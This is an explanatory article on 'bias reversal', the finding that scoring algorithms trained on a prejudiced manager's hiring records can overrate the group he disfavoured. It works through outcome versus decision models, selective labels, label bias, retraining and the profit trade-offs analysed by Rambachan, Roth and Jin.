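# Bias reversal: scoring algorithms that favour disadvantaged applicants, and what they cost

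## What bias reversal means and how algorithms learn from past decisions

Bias reversal is a possible side effect of training a scoring algorithm on a prejudiced decision-maker's records. The more prejudiced the decision-maker was against a group, the more favourably the algorithm scores that group. The economists Rambachan and Roth described the effect in a 2019 working paper, *Bias In, Bias Out?*, and named it in the version they published in 2020. It could matter wherever institutions screen people, including in hiring, lending, university admission, bail and police searches.

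Suppose one manager has chosen a firm's new staff for years. He dislikes applicants from a certain group and hires them only when they are exceptionally good. The firm now wants a computer program to rank applicants, and it has only his old files to build one from. How will the program rank applicants from that group?

Most people would guess that an algorithm trained on a firm's biased hiring decisions will repeat the bias. Lawyers and computer scientists call this "bias in, bias out", and it is also known as bias inheritance. Amazon is the usual example. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) recounts a Reuters report that the company used a secret recruiting algorithm that scored men above women, and later abandoned the project. Bias reversal is the opposite outcome, in which the algorithm favours the group that past decisions disadvantaged. Which outcome a firm gets depends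 on how its records of past decisions were produced and on what its programmers choose to predict.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, cite a 2020 industry survey in which 55 per cent of US firms used predictive analytics in personnel decisions, and 41 per cent used algorithms to predict how well a worker would fit. Employers mostly use these programs at the start of hiring, when a recruiter may have thousands of applications for a handful of jobs and has to pick people for a first interview.

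### From old files to a score

A scoring algorithm takes facts about a person and returns a number, usually an estimate of how likely that person is to do well. Nobody writes the formula by hand. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) distinguish two programs that people often treat as one. The trainer produces the formula from past cases, and the screener is that formula, which the firm runs on each new applicant.

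The past cases sit in something like a spreadsheet, with a row for each person and columns for what the application form contained, such as schooling, previous jobs and test results. Another column, the label, holds the outcome to predict, which might be first-year sales or whether the person was still in the job after two years. Somebody has to choose the label, and the choice matters. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a police department that uses arrests as its label. The department will end up ranking highly the applicants who would make many arrests, and it may miss the ones who would get on well with the neighbourhood.

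Once people have chosen the rows, the columns and the label, the training algorithm builds a formula from the correlations between the columns and the label. If left-handed officers did no better or worse than right-handed ones, handedness gets no weight in the formula. If graduates did much better than non-graduates, a degree will probably get some weight. A new applicant's score is roughly the average label of the past people who resemble her on paper, so it depends heavily on which past people are in the data.

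To turn scores into decisions, the firm needs a cut-off. The usual rule is to accept an applicant with recorded characteristics *x* if her score *s*(*x*) is at least some number *c*. A small change in the score can decide whether an applicant gets the job if her score is close to *c*, but makes no difference if it is far above or below.

### What is missing from the files

The firm learns how an applicant turns out only if the manager hires that person, so its data have no outcome label for anyone he rejected. Such data have selective labels, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loans, school and job admissions, healthcare and criminal justice as areas where they occur. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A judge can learn whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if the defendant goes free,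 so judges' earlier decisions determine which outcomes are available to anyone building a risk score.

When an outcome is missing from a firm's records, it may exist where the firm cannot see it, or it may never have happened. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for both cases. An applicant whom a manager turned away may be an excellent engineer at a rival company, which someone could in principle check. A borrower whom a bank refused never had that loan to repay, so there is no outcome to check.

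The blanks also make a score harder to test. Programmers normally check a score on cases they held back from training, but those cases come from the same manager's files and have the same gaps. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) writes that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system that people want to improve. A lending score can look accurate and fair among approved borrowers but be inaccurate and unfair across all applicants.

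All this would do less harm if the manager had hired at random or relied only on what is in the file. Hired and rejected applicants with the same CV would then be alike on average, and the hired ones could represent the rejected ones. But he also interviewed people. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, divides what such a manager knows into a documented part (education, grades, years of experience) and an undocumented part, such as an applicant's demeanour, manner of speaking and way with people. The programmers have only the documented part. Two applicants who look identical in the spreadsheet may have struck the manager differently in person, and he hired the one who impressed him.

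How much goes unrecorded varies by setting. At the large company that Li and colleagues studied, recruiters chose people for a first interview from their résumés, without meeting them. Li and colleagues therefore think it realistic to assume that the recruiters knew little that is missing from the data. An effect that depends on unrecorded impressions would probably be smaller there than after an interview.

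### What kind of prejudice

Prejudice needs a definition too, because different kinds leave different traces in the files. The usual definition comes from Gary Becker's work in the 1950s. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), Becker recalls dropping the common assumption that employers consider only a worker's productivity. He instead assigned people "discrimination coefficients", which measure how much traits such as race and gender affect their tastes. An employer with such a taste acts as if hiring someone from the group carried an extra cost unrelated to the work. Economists call this taste-based discrimination and distinguish it from statistical discrimination, in which the employer need not dislike anybody but uses visible traits to estimate qualities he cannot observe.

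Jin turns the taste into a rule for hiring. The manager gains an amount *x_q* from a qualified hire and loses *x_u* from an unqualified one. After reading the application and holding the interview he puts the probability that she is qualified at κ. He hires her if

κ · *x_q* − (1 − κ) · *x_u* > τ

where τ is his prejudice, in the same units as the gain and the loss. Rearranged, the rule is that κ must exceed (*x_u* + τ) / (*x_q* + *x_u*). Suppose the gain and the loss are both 1. A manager without prejudice has τ = 0 and hires anyone he thinks more likely than not to be qualified. With τ = 0.4 he wants to be more than 70 per cent sure. At τ = 1 he hires nobody from the group however good they are, and a negative τ means that he favours them.

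In this model, the manager estimates κ correctly for everyone, and his prejudice only makes him set a higher bar for the applicants he is prejudiced against. τ need not represent hatred, since Rambachan and Roth note that costs or misperceptions could produce the same behaviour.

Real prejudice may not work like a higher bar. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a man who feels threatened by women who are "too competent" and so hires only women whose interviews were below average. Like the manager with the high bar, he is prejudiced and goes by the interview. But the women he hires are weaker than their applications suggest, so a program trained on his files will underestimate how well women perform. Anyone applying the theory of bias reversal to an actual firm has to ask which kind of prejudice shaped its hiring.

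So far the label column has had gaps but no errors, although in practice its entries may also be wrong. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the term label bias for systematic error in the record of an outcome. Tools for predicting crime train on arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who breaks the law. Tools for predicting medical need often train on medical spending. In the firm, the obvious danger is that the prejudiced manager also writes the performance reviews and records good workers from the disfavoured group as mediocre.

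Rambachan and Roth assume there is no label bias, meaning that the data accurately record how people performed even if those people were selected unfairly. This is easy to accept for a salesman whose revenue is recorded, but much harder for a job in which the only record of performance is the boss's opinion.

### Two scores from the same files

The programmers can now train two quite different scores. An outcome model uses only the people the manager hired and predicts whether they turned out well. A decision model uses everyone who applied and predicts whether the manager hired them. In Jin's notation, which other sections will need, θ is what the file records about an applicant, *Q* equals 1 if she is qualified and *A* equals 1 if the manager accepted her. The outcome model is then

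*s*₁(θ) = E[*Q* | θ, *A* = 1]

or the share of qualified people among accepted applicants with that file, and the decision model is

*s*₂(θ) = E[*A* | θ]

or the share of all applicants with that file whom he accepted.

The two can differ widely. For example, 100 people from the disfavoured group might apply with much the same CV, and the manager might hire 20 of them, of whom 15 do well.

| | Outcome model (*s*₁) | Decision model (*s*₂) |
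|---|---|---|
| Rows it trains on | The 20 he hired | All 100 who applied |
| Label | Did the person do well? | Did the manager hire the person? |
| Score for the next applicant with this CV | 15/20 = 0.75 | 20/100 = 0.20 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the next such applicant is hired under the outcome model and rejected under the decision model. Neither number shows how many of the other 80 would have done well.

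A firm that wants good workers may still train a program to imitate its manager, partly because this decision model has a label for every past applicant. Jin adds that management may ask engineers for some target that makes selection easier, and past hiring decisions are a leading option. Rambachan and Roth point to several papers that describe the practice as common in software for automating hiring. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that such a score reproduces whatever bias went into the old decisions.

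Labels in real systems can fall between outcomes and decisions. The main models of Li and colleagues predict whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if the firm interviewed her. Like outcome models, they train on people the firm did interview, but someone at the firm decides whether to make an offer. Li and colleagues also train a decision model to mimic the recruiters' choices.

Both the outcome model and the decision model are unadjusted predictors. They fit the recorded data as closely as possible, and their designers don't correct for group membership or for the way past decisions filtered the data. In Rambachan and Roth's basic set-up, race is still one of the inputs, and the trainer treats it like any other.

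### Reversal by accident and favouring by design

The terminology in this field is confusing, partly because the paper that started it first used an existing phrase for a different idea. In the 2019 draft, Rambachan and Roth called their effect "algorithmic affirmative action". Chander (2017), in *The Racist Algorithm?*, had already used that phrase for a deliberate practice. Chander argued that if discrimination runs through the facts on which algorithms train, designers should take account of race and gender to counteract it. Bent uses the phrase in Chander's sense, as do Ho and Xiang (2020), who examine the legal risks in *Affirmative Algorithms*. By the time of publication in 2020, Rambachan and Roth had switched to "bias reversal", which is a better name, but searching for either phrase still turns up both ideas.

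Bias reversal in Rambachan and Roth's sense happens without anyone at the firm intending to help the group. Programmers train an outcome model in the ordinary way, and the higher scores follow mathematically from the conditions already described (selective labels, a taste-based discriminator, and information he did not record). The claim is only that the group's scores rise as the old manager's prejudice rises, not that the group will score higher than other applicants or that its scores are fair at any particular level of prejudice. Rambachan and Roth expressly decline to take a position on whether any given score is fair.

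Deliberate favouring is a designer's choice to raise a disadvantaged group's scores or chances, whether by adding points, lowering the cut-off or building a constraint into the training. The designer also decides how much to help, whereas the size of an unplanned reversal depends on a manager's past decisions. If the firm could learn how every rejected applicant would have performed, and trained on that, the reversal would vanish but a ten-point bonus would remain. A designer who adds the bonus also knows which group it is for, which may matter a lot in court.

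For these reasons, a claim about one does not necessarily hold for the other. A bank cannot use a theorem about the profits from an outcome model to predict what will happen if it lowers its cut-off for one group. Similarly, a ruling against bonus points does not necessarily apply to a firm whose unadjusted score happens to favour a group.

Even so, both raise the same three questions. The first is whether the favoured scores are accurate, since a score can be generous to a group and still be a poor guide to how its members will do. The second is who gains and who loses. The applicants who get in are the obvious winners, but some may end up in jobs they cannot do or with loans they cannot repay. Others lose the places they would have had, and the firm's profits may be affected. The third is whether the law allows such scores. For the United States, Bent divides this into whether deliberate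 favouring is consistent with the statutes against intentional discrimination and whether, where the Constitution applies, it is consistent with equal protection.

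## Theory: why training on prejudiced decisions can favour the rejected group

Bias reversal arises because a manager who holds one group to a higher standard hires fewer of its members, but those he hires are unusually strong. An outcome model is trained only on the people hired, so it predicts that everyone in the group with the same file would do as well as they did.

### The manager's rule

Rambachan and Roth describe each applicant by four quantities. *X* is what the file records (Jin's θ), and *U* is whatever else the manager notices, for example in an interview. *R* is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. *Y* is 1 if the person would do well in the job and 0 if not. The manager sees *X*, *U* and *R*, works out the applicant's chance of success, and accepts if

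E[*Y* | *X*, *U*, *R*] ≥ *c* + τ*R*

where *c* is the bar for the advantaged group and τ is the extra he demands from the disadvantaged one. Here τ is a probability that adds directly to the bar, whereas Jin measures it in the units of the manager's gains and losses. The programmers never see *U*, and they have *Y* only for the people he hired.

Rambachan and Roth first set up the model for police searches, where the signs are the opposite of those in hiring. An officer searches someone if the chance of finding contraband is at least *c* − τ*R*, so a prejudiced officer searches more people from the group, and a high score is bad for the person who gets it. They prove their main result, Theorem 1, for police searches, and their simulation, built from New York stop-and-frisk records, agreed with it. Changing the sign of τ then gives the hiring version, Corollary 3. This numbering follows the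 February 2020 manuscript. In the conference version, the hiring result is Corollary 6, and Theorems 2 and 3, on bias inheritance, are Theorems 3 and 4.

### A worked example

Suppose 300 people from each group apply with identical files. In both groups, a third have a 0.3 chance of success, a third have 0.5 and a third have 0.7, so the average is 0.5. The manager can tell these people apart because he has interviewed them. He requires a chance of at least 0.4 from the advantaged group and 0.6 from the disadvantaged group, so *c* = 0.4 and τ = 0.2.

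He hires the 200 people in the advantaged group whose chance of doing well is 0.5 or 0.7, and about 120 of them do well. In the disadvantaged group, he hires only the 100 people whose chance is 0.7, and about 70 of them do well.

| | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 300 |
| Hired | 200 | 100 |
| Hired and did well | 120 | 70 |
| Outcome model's score | 120/200 = 0.6 | 70/100 = 0.7 |
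| Decision model's score | 200/300 = 2/3 | 100/300 = 1/3 |
| True average chance | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Although the two groups are equally good, the outcome model scores the disadvantaged group higher and the decision model scores it much lower. A firm that applied a cut-off of 0.65 to the outcome model would hire every disadvantaged applicant with this file and none of the advantaged ones. If the manager had not been prejudiced, both groups would have scored 0.6.

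### The proof

The general argument takes only a few lines. For applicants with file *x* from group *r*, let μ be their average chance of success, and let *U*\* be the amount by which a particular applicant's chance differs from μ. In the example μ is 0.5 and *U*\* is −0.2, 0 or 0.2. The manager accepts anyone whose *U*\* is at least *T* = *c* + τ*r* − μ, so the outcome model's score is

E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, *R* = *r*, *A* = 1] = μ + E[*U*\* | *U*\* ≥ *T*]

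with *A* = 1 for the people he accepted. The last term is a premium for having passed the manager's inspection. *U*\* averages zero across all applicants with the file, so its average among those above a bar cannot be negative, and the outcome model over-predicts for the group as a whole if he turned anyone away on the strength of *U*. Raising *T* removes the lowest values still in the average, so the premium can only grow or stay the same. For the disadvantaged group, *T* rises one for one with τ. For the advantaged group τ drops out of *T* altogether, and their scores do not move. The premium in the example is 0.1 for the advantaged and 0.2 for the disadvantaged.

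A small increase in prejudice does not always raise the score. If the manager's bar for the disadvantaged group went from 0.52 to 0.68, he would still hire the same 100 people. Above 0.7 he would hire nobody, and there would be no score to compute. Jin proves that the score always rises with prejudice when signals vary continuously and are more likely to be high for qualified applicants.

The result for scores also holds for hiring. Whatever cut-off the firm picks, after training on a severely prejudiced manager's files it would hire everyone from the disadvantaged group whom it would hire after training on a mildly prejudiced manager's files.

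The same inference can be correct in another setting. *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2018) models an employer who recruits from a selective college and knows its admission rule for each group. If the college set a higher bar for one group, the employer is right to think better of that group's graduates, because each of them cleared it. The outcome model, however, scores the firm's new applicants as if they had already impressed the manager, who has not yet screened them.

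### Two ways to get bias inheritance instead

Two other choices of label produce the result most people expect. In Theorem 2, the programmers train a model to predict the manager's decisions. A more prejudiced manager sets a higher bar for the group and accepts a smaller share of it, so the group's score falls.

Theorem 3 covers a label that looks more like an outcome. The programmers keep every applicant in the data and count the rejected ones as failures, so the label is 1 only for someone who was hired and did well. In the example, the advantaged group then scores 120/300 = 0.4 and the disadvantaged group 70/300 = 0.23. Rambachan and Roth report that this labelling is common in certain medical applications, and Li and colleagues describe it as common in screening job applicants too. Li and colleagues avoided both labels in their main models because using either one conflates a recruiter's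 decision with its quality.

In the outcome model, prejudice affects who is in the data, but each label is correct. In the other two models, everyone is in the data and prejudice affects the labels, because a good applicant whom the manager rejected is recorded as a zero. In practice, the difference can be a single step in preparing the data. If a programmer fills the blanks in the outcome column with zeros, perhaps to avoid a software error, the disadvantaged group's lead of 0.1 becomes a deficit of 0.17.

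Jin also shows how the scores from the outcome model and the decision model relate for any one file. If the manager favours the group so strongly that he accepts everybody, the decision model's score is 1 and the outcome model's score is the true average. As he becomes more prejudiced, the decision model's score falls towards zero and the outcome model's score rises. The two scores are therefore equal at exactly one level of prejudice. Jin uses this fact to compare the profits from the two models.

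### Statistical bias and favourability

"Bias" has two meanings in this literature, which Rambachan and Roth separate. Statistical bias is the gap between the score and the truth, which for the disadvantaged group is E[*Y* | *X*, *R* = 1, *A* = 1] − E[*Y* | *X*, *R* = 1]. Favourability is whether the score makes the firm more likely to choose people from the group. In hiring, a more prejudiced manager increases both. In the example, the score for the disadvantaged group is wrong by 0.2, whereas an unprejudiced manager's files would have made it wrong by 0.1, and the extra error favours the group.

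Police officers search people who behave suspiciously in ways that nobody records, so a model trained on searches normally overstates how many people carry contraband. Prejudiced officers search the disadvantaged group more freely. In the extreme case they search all of its members, so there is no selection and the predictions for that group are correct. Prejudice in the training data therefore makes the search score both more favourable to the group and more accurate, whereas it makes the hiring score more favourable but less accurate.

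### What the result depends on

Bias reversal depends on accurate records of outcomes, and a little label bias can undo it. Suppose the manager in the example also writes the performance reviews and marks one in seven of the good workers from the disadvantaged group as failures. The group's score drops from 0.7 to 0.6, level with the advantaged group's. If he marks down one in four, it drops to about 0.53. Accurate records can also mislead. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a university whose campus is so hostile to women that their grades suffer. A model trained on those grades will predict worse results for women who apply later.

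The premium arises only if the unrecorded information helps predict who will succeed. If the manager learned nothing about this from his interviews, *U*\* would be zero for everyone. Prejudice could then remove some kinds of file from the data entirely, but it would not change the score for any file that remained. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* relies on a similar assumption, that the decision gives no further information about the outcome once the file and the group are known.

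Li and colleagues could test whether résumé screeners were using useful hidden information, because the company they studied assigned applicants to screeners at random. A screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50 per cent more applicants than one at the 25th. If the screeners had been using such information, the strict ones' picks should have done better in interviews, just as the hires who faced the higher bar do better in the example. They did no better, and if anything the lenient screeners' picks did slightly better. So the screeners seem not to have been using the hidden information that bias reversal requires. A standard model trained on the interviewed applicants would have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees from 9.4 to 4.2 per cent. Disadvantaged groups therefore cannot count on an outcome model to help them, although this result does not show that the model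 inherited prejudice, since Li and colleagues did not vary the recruiters' prejudice.

The reversal depends largely on the manager's prejudice acting as a higher bar for disadvantaged applicants. The man who hires only women with below-average interviews was one exception. Kleinberg and colleagues describe another, a firm that deliberately hires the least productive minority applicants to establish a "bad track record" for the group. In the worked example, such a firm would hire the people at 0.3, and the group's score would become 0.3. Carelessness could have a similar but milder effect. A manager who hired a few disadvantaged applicants without considering their interviews would get average ones, and the group would score 0.5 against the advantaged group's 0.6.

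Some mistaken beliefs fit the model, but others may not. A manager who underrates everyone in the group by 0.2 and applies a bar of 0.4 behaves exactly like one who rates them accurately and applies a bar of 0.6. But Rambachan and Roth warn that stereotypes, or judgements that are noisier for one group than for another, may lead to different conclusions. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, fitted a model of evaluators' decisions to data from an online micro-lending platform and found gender bias in both preferences and beliefs. They report that machine-learning algorithms could mitigate both kinds. This is some evidence that algorithms do not automatically inherit the bias in the decisions they are trained on, though it does not show that they reverse it.

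Managers also make random mistakes. Rambachan and Roth show in their Proposition 1 that the result still holds if these errors are unrelated to the applicant's real ability and their distribution has a "strictly increasing hazard". The normal distribution meets this condition, but distributions with very heavy tails do not. If huge misjudgements were common, most of the few applicants who met a very high standard might have been overrated by chance, and raising the standard further would not select better ones. Errors that meet the condition still weaken the effect. If the manager's estimates in the example have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the scores become about 0.56 and 0.62, and the disadvantaged group's lead falls by roughly half.

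The theorem also doesn't account for sample size. A severely prejudiced manager may hire only a handful of people from the group, and a score based on five of them could be far too high or far too low.

Finally, the basic model is group-aware. A group-blind model gives the same score to everyone with the same file, so in the example it pools the hires from both groups and scores all 600 applicants at 190/300, or 0.63. Without the manager's prejudice, they would all have scored 0.6. The advantaged applicants therefore share the gain. The gain would also disappear if the manager became so prejudiced that he hired nobody from the disadvantaged group, because the pool would then contain only advantaged hires and the score would return to 0.6.

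When files differ between groups, the gap in scores can move against the disadvantaged group. Rambachan and Roth give a policing example that also applies to hiring. Suppose the file contains a single yes-or-no fact, which is "yes" for nearly all advantaged applicants and "no" for nearly all disadvantaged ones. Suppose also that when the manager raises his bar, the disadvantaged applicants who lose out are the few with a "yes". Only the scores of "yes" files then change, and most of those files belong to the advantaged group. But if the file identifies the group perfectly, hiding the group makes no difference, and bias reversal still occurs. Such proxies therefore allow the reversal in this model, although critics usually regard them as a way for discrimination to get around a ban on using race.

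### What the theorem compares

Corollary 3 compares a more prejudiced manager with a less prejudiced one, so it does not guarantee that the disadvantaged group will score higher than the advantaged group. The disadvantaged group scored higher in the worked example because the two groups were equally able. If the disadvantaged applicants' chances were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 instead, an unprejudiced manager's files would give them a score of 0.5, against 0.6 for the advantaged group. The files of a manager with a bar of 0.6 would raise their score to 0.6, equal to the advantaged group's. A more prejudiced manager could not raise it further, because he would hire none of them.

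Kannan and colleagues show that such a starting gap can arise even when a college treats both groups equally. In their model, the college applies the same exam threshold to everyone, and the exam is equally noisy for both groups. If the groups differ in average ability or in spread, a rational employer will still form different expectations of graduates with the same grades, and will demand better grades from the group with the lower average or the wider spread.

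Rambachan and Roth's one argument about fairness is that if a score trained on a prejudiced manager's files is unfair to the disadvantaged group, a score trained on an unprejudiced manager's files must be at least as unfair, because it is harsher on that group and treats everyone else the same. This is persuasive about the disadvantaged group, but it doesn't consider unfairness to the advantaged group. In the worked example, the advantaged applicants have the stronger complaint, because they are just as able but score 0.1 lower.

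### When the manager favoured the group

The theorem also implies, as Rambachan and Roth warn, that an algorithm trained on the decisions of an employer who practised affirmative action could be biased against the group that employer favoured. A negative τ represents this case in the model, and Jin's version of the theorem explicitly covers negative values.

Suppose the manager in the original example sets the bar at 0.2 for the disadvantaged group and leaves it at 0.4 for the advantaged group. He hires all 300 disadvantaged applicants, and about 150 do well. The outcome model scores the disadvantaged group at 0.5, which is correct, and the equally able advantaged group at 0.6, which is too high. A firm with a cut-off of 0.55 would reject every disadvantaged applicant with this file. The decision model would reproduce the manager's policy, with scores of 1 for the disadvantaged group and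 2/3 for the advantaged group.

### Retraining on the firm's own hires

A firm that hires by score also produces new training data. In the prejudiced manager's files, the disadvantaged group scored 0.7 and the advantaged group 0.6. If the firm drops interviews and each year hires all 300 applicants from whichever group scores higher, it hires the disadvantaged group first. No interview has selected these people, so only about 150 of them do well. Adding them to the old files lowers the group's score to 220/400, or 0.55, so the next year the firm hires the advantaged group. That group's score then falls to 270/500, or 0.54, and the disadvantaged group scores higher again. Both scores drift towards the true figure of 0.5. Under these conditions bias reversal is temporary, because hiring on the score alone removes the selection that caused it.

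The overrating can last much longer if people continue to screen the algorithm's choices. Li and colleagues consider a model that selects 50 theatre majors for interview when the firm's recruiters interview only five of them. If the recruiters picked the best five using information that is not in the data, the model will keep overrating theatre majors however often the firm retrains it. If the firm had interviewed all 50, the model would have learned how good they were.

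The same distinction matters when a firm deliberately favours a group. If the firm lowers the group's cut-off and hires on the score alone, the people it hires with any given file are typical of applicants with that file, and retraining makes the group's scores more accurate. If it instead tells interviewers to be more lenient with the group, they will apply a lower standard to what they see in person. The retrained model will then score the group below equally able applicants who faced the ordinary standard. The firm would have to favour the group more and more to hire the same number of its members, and if it ended the policy and relied on the score, it might hire very few. It could avoid some of this by recording the interviewers' ratings and training on those too, so that the file included more of what they saw.

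Errors against a group are harder to correct than errors in its favour. A firm that overrates people hires them and sees how they perform, but a firm that underrates them turns them away and gets no new outcomes that could correct the low score. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, call this censoring. In one simulation, they began with training data that contained no successful members of a subgroup making up 15 per cent of the population. The model rejected everyone in the subgroup in every later round, despite repeated retraining.

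The firm might never notice, because the model can look accurate on the firm's own data. Chien and colleagues measured how often each model ranked a random success above a random failure. On its own accumulated data, the model that shut out the subgroup got 81 per cent of such pairs right, slightly more than the 80 per cent for a model that started from representative data. On an unbiased sample of the population, the figures were 66 and 76 per cent. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that fairness checks can fail in the same way if the firm runs them only on people it has accepted. One popular test compares the rates at which qualified people from each group are accepted. Among accepted people, that rate is 100 per cent for every group, so the model always passes.

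Chien and colleagues examine two remedies. The firm can accept some rejected applicants at random and see how they do, or it can tell applicants what to change to be accepted. Random acceptance may harm people who then default on a loan or lose a job. Advice yields useful data only if the recommended change really improves the applicant's prospects. Otherwise, people may learn to pass the test without getting better at the work.

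## Theory: what reversal does to accuracy and profit

Bias reversal gets more disadvantaged applicants hired by overrating them, which can be expensive for the firm. In the worked example, the outcome model scores the disadvantaged group at 0.7 when only half of its members would do well. Jin concludes that if the manager was prejudiced enough, the firm earns more from the decision model, which repeats his prejudice, than from the outcome model.

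### How the firm decides

Jin's firm has no prejudice of its own. It gains *v_q* from each qualified person it hires, loses *v_u* from each unqualified one, and gets nothing from anyone it rejects. These amounts may differ from the manager's *x_q* and *x_u*. From an applicant with score *s*, the firm expects

*s* · *v_q* − (1 − *s*) · *v_u*

and it hires her if this is above zero, which means that *s* must exceed *v_u* / (*v_u* + *v_q*). Jin calls this cut-off β.

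The firm's mistake is to treat either score as the applicant's chance of being qualified.

Suppose that in the worked example a good hire is worth 7 to the firm and a bad one costs it 13, so that β = 13/20 = 0.65. The outcome model gives each disadvantaged applicant a score of 0.7, so the firm expects to make 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 13 = 1 on each and hires all 300. Their true chance of being a good hire is 0.5, so the firm actually makes 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 13 = −3 on each, a total loss of 900. The decision model gives them a score of 1/3, so the firm hires none. Rejecting them is the more profitable choice, but the firm makes it only because the manager was prejudiced.

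If the manager had instead accepted everyone in the group, the results would swap.

| | Outcome model | Decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's bar was 0.6 | Score 0.7, hires all, loses 3 each | Score 0.33, hires nobody |
| Manager accepted everyone | Score 0.5, hires nobody | Score 1, hires all, loses 3 each |

### Profit as prejudice rises

Jin proves a similar pattern for a group whose members have many different files. The file is now a single number θ, and φ(θ), the true share of qualified people among applicants with that file, rises with θ. With either model, the firm ends up hiring everyone whose file is above some minimum *t*. Its average profit per applicant is

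∫ [(*v_q* + *v_u*) φ(θ) − *v_u*] *f*(θ) dθ, taken over all θ above *t*

where *f* describes how common each file is. The bracket is the expected payoff from one applicant, and it is negative whenever φ(θ) is below β. The ideal minimum is therefore the file at which φ(θ) equals β.

If the manager accepted everyone, the outcome model is accurate and the firm uses the ideal minimum. More prejudice raises the scores, which lowers the minimum. The firm then also accepts applicants whose true chance is below β and loses money on them, so profit from the outcome model falls as past prejudice rises.

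The decision model's minimum moves the other way, rising as the manager becomes more demanding. If he accepted everyone, the firm hires everyone too. As the minimum rises, it at first excludes only unprofitable applicants, and it reaches the ideal at a level of prejudice Jin calls τ₀. Beyond τ₀, the firm also rejects profitable applicants. Profit from the decision model therefore rises and then falls, approaching zero as the manager's hiring does.

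Jin's main theorem is that the two profit curves cross exactly once if *v_u*(1 − π) > *v_q*π, where π is the share of the whole group who are qualified. The condition means hiring everybody in the group would lose money. The outcome model earns more below the crossing, and the decision model earns more above it. At the crossing, the two models have the same minimum file, so the firm would hire the same people with either.

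Jin also simulated the model with π = 0.5, *v_q* = 5, *v_u* = 6 and *x_q* = *x_u* = 5. In one version, the applicants' signals followed normal distributions, with a mean of 4 for qualified people and 2 for unqualified people. Other versions used exponential distributions (rates 1/3 and 1) and gamma distributions (shape 3, with the same rates). The curves crossed once in every version, including those with Poisson and binomial signals, which are discrete and not covered by the theorem.

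### Where the curves cross

The crossing can come at a surprisingly low level of prejudice. Everyone the manager accepted had a chance of being qualified above his bar, (*x_u* + τ) / (*x_q* + *x_u*), so their average is above it too. The outcome model therefore scores every file above that bar, even the weakest. If the bar is at least as high as the firm's cut-off, the firm hires the whole group.

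With the values in Jin's simulations, this happens once τ reaches 5/11, or about 0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5. Profit then stays at −0.5 per applicant, the result of hiring everybody. In Proposition 3.4, Jin claims that profit falls strictly at every level of prejudice, which cannot be right beyond this point, but the single-crossing result still holds.

Now suppose the firm values good and bad hires exactly as the manager did. His bar is at least as high as the firm's cut-off unless he favoured the group. If he was fair or prejudiced against the group, the outcome model makes the firm hire everyone at a loss, whereas the decision model at least rejects the weakest applicants. The outcome model can therefore earn more than the decision model only if the manager favoured the group, in which case there was no prejudice to reverse.

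If what the file shows and what the manager sees in person are independent among equally qualified people, the formulas give the following profits per applicant for the normal case.

| Prejudice (τ) | Manager's bar | Profit, outcome model | Profit, decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.5 | 0.05 | 1.60 | 1.29 |
| −3.9 | 0.11 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 1.48 |

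A firm using only the files could earn at most 1.63. Copying a fair manager earns almost exactly that, while an outcome model trained on the same manager's hires loses money. So most of the damage in this case comes from selection by interview, not prejudice. Even so, at τ = 4 every applicant in the group scores above 0.9, although only half are qualified.

### When the inflated score is right

A large error doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Suppose that 300 disadvantaged applicants have the same file, and that a third of them are certain to do well while the rest have a chance of 0.55, which makes the average 0.7. With a bar of 0.6, the manager hires only the certain successes. The outcome model then gives the file a score of 1, which is 0.3 too high, but the firm still gains by hiring all 300, at 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 13 = 1 each. The decision model gives the file a score of 1/3, so the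 firm wrongly rejects all the applicants and forgoes a total gain of 300.

The outcome model's score is too high by 0.3 here, compared with 0.2 in the original example, yet it leads to the better decision. An error costs the firm money only if the score and the true chance are on opposite sides of the cut-off.

Jin's Assumption 3.9 rules out such cases on average. It requires that, when prejudice is above τ₀, the applicants whom the firm would hire under the outcome model but reject under the decision model have an average chance of being qualified below β. In the case just described, the chance is 0.7, above the cut-off of 0.65. A few such applicants can still exist if enough weaker ones bring the average below β.

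Jin knows of no continuous distribution that breaks the assumption and suspects it may always hold. The assumption follows from the rest of the model over part of the range. Once the manager's bar reaches the firm's cut-off, the outcome model lets everyone in, so the disputed applicants are those with the weakest files. Their average cannot be higher than the group's average, π, which the theorem already requires to be below β.

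The condition that hiring the whole group would lose money is more open to doubt than Assumption 3.9. Jin argues that it describes the firms that would want an algorithm. This is reasonable for a firm with thousands of unsorted applications, but less so if every applicant already holds a demanding licence, or if a trial period limits the loss from a bad hire. If a bad hire in the original example cost 6 instead of 13, the cut-off would be 0.46, and hiring everyone at a true chance of 0.5 would earn an average of 0.5 per hire. The decision model would still reject them all. Jin's results imply that the outcome model earns more at extreme levels of prejudice when the condition fails.

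Jin also writes that firms can observe whether the condition holds. But π covers rejected applicants too, and the firm has no outcome data for them.

### Two groups and a limited number of jobs

Jin counts only the profit from disadvantaged applicants. In the original example, the decision model scores the advantaged group at 2/3, just above the cut-off, so the firm hires all 300 and loses 3 on each. The outcome model scores them at 0.6, so the firm rejects them. Across both groups, the firm loses 900 with either model, so copying the manager's decisions no longer saves money.

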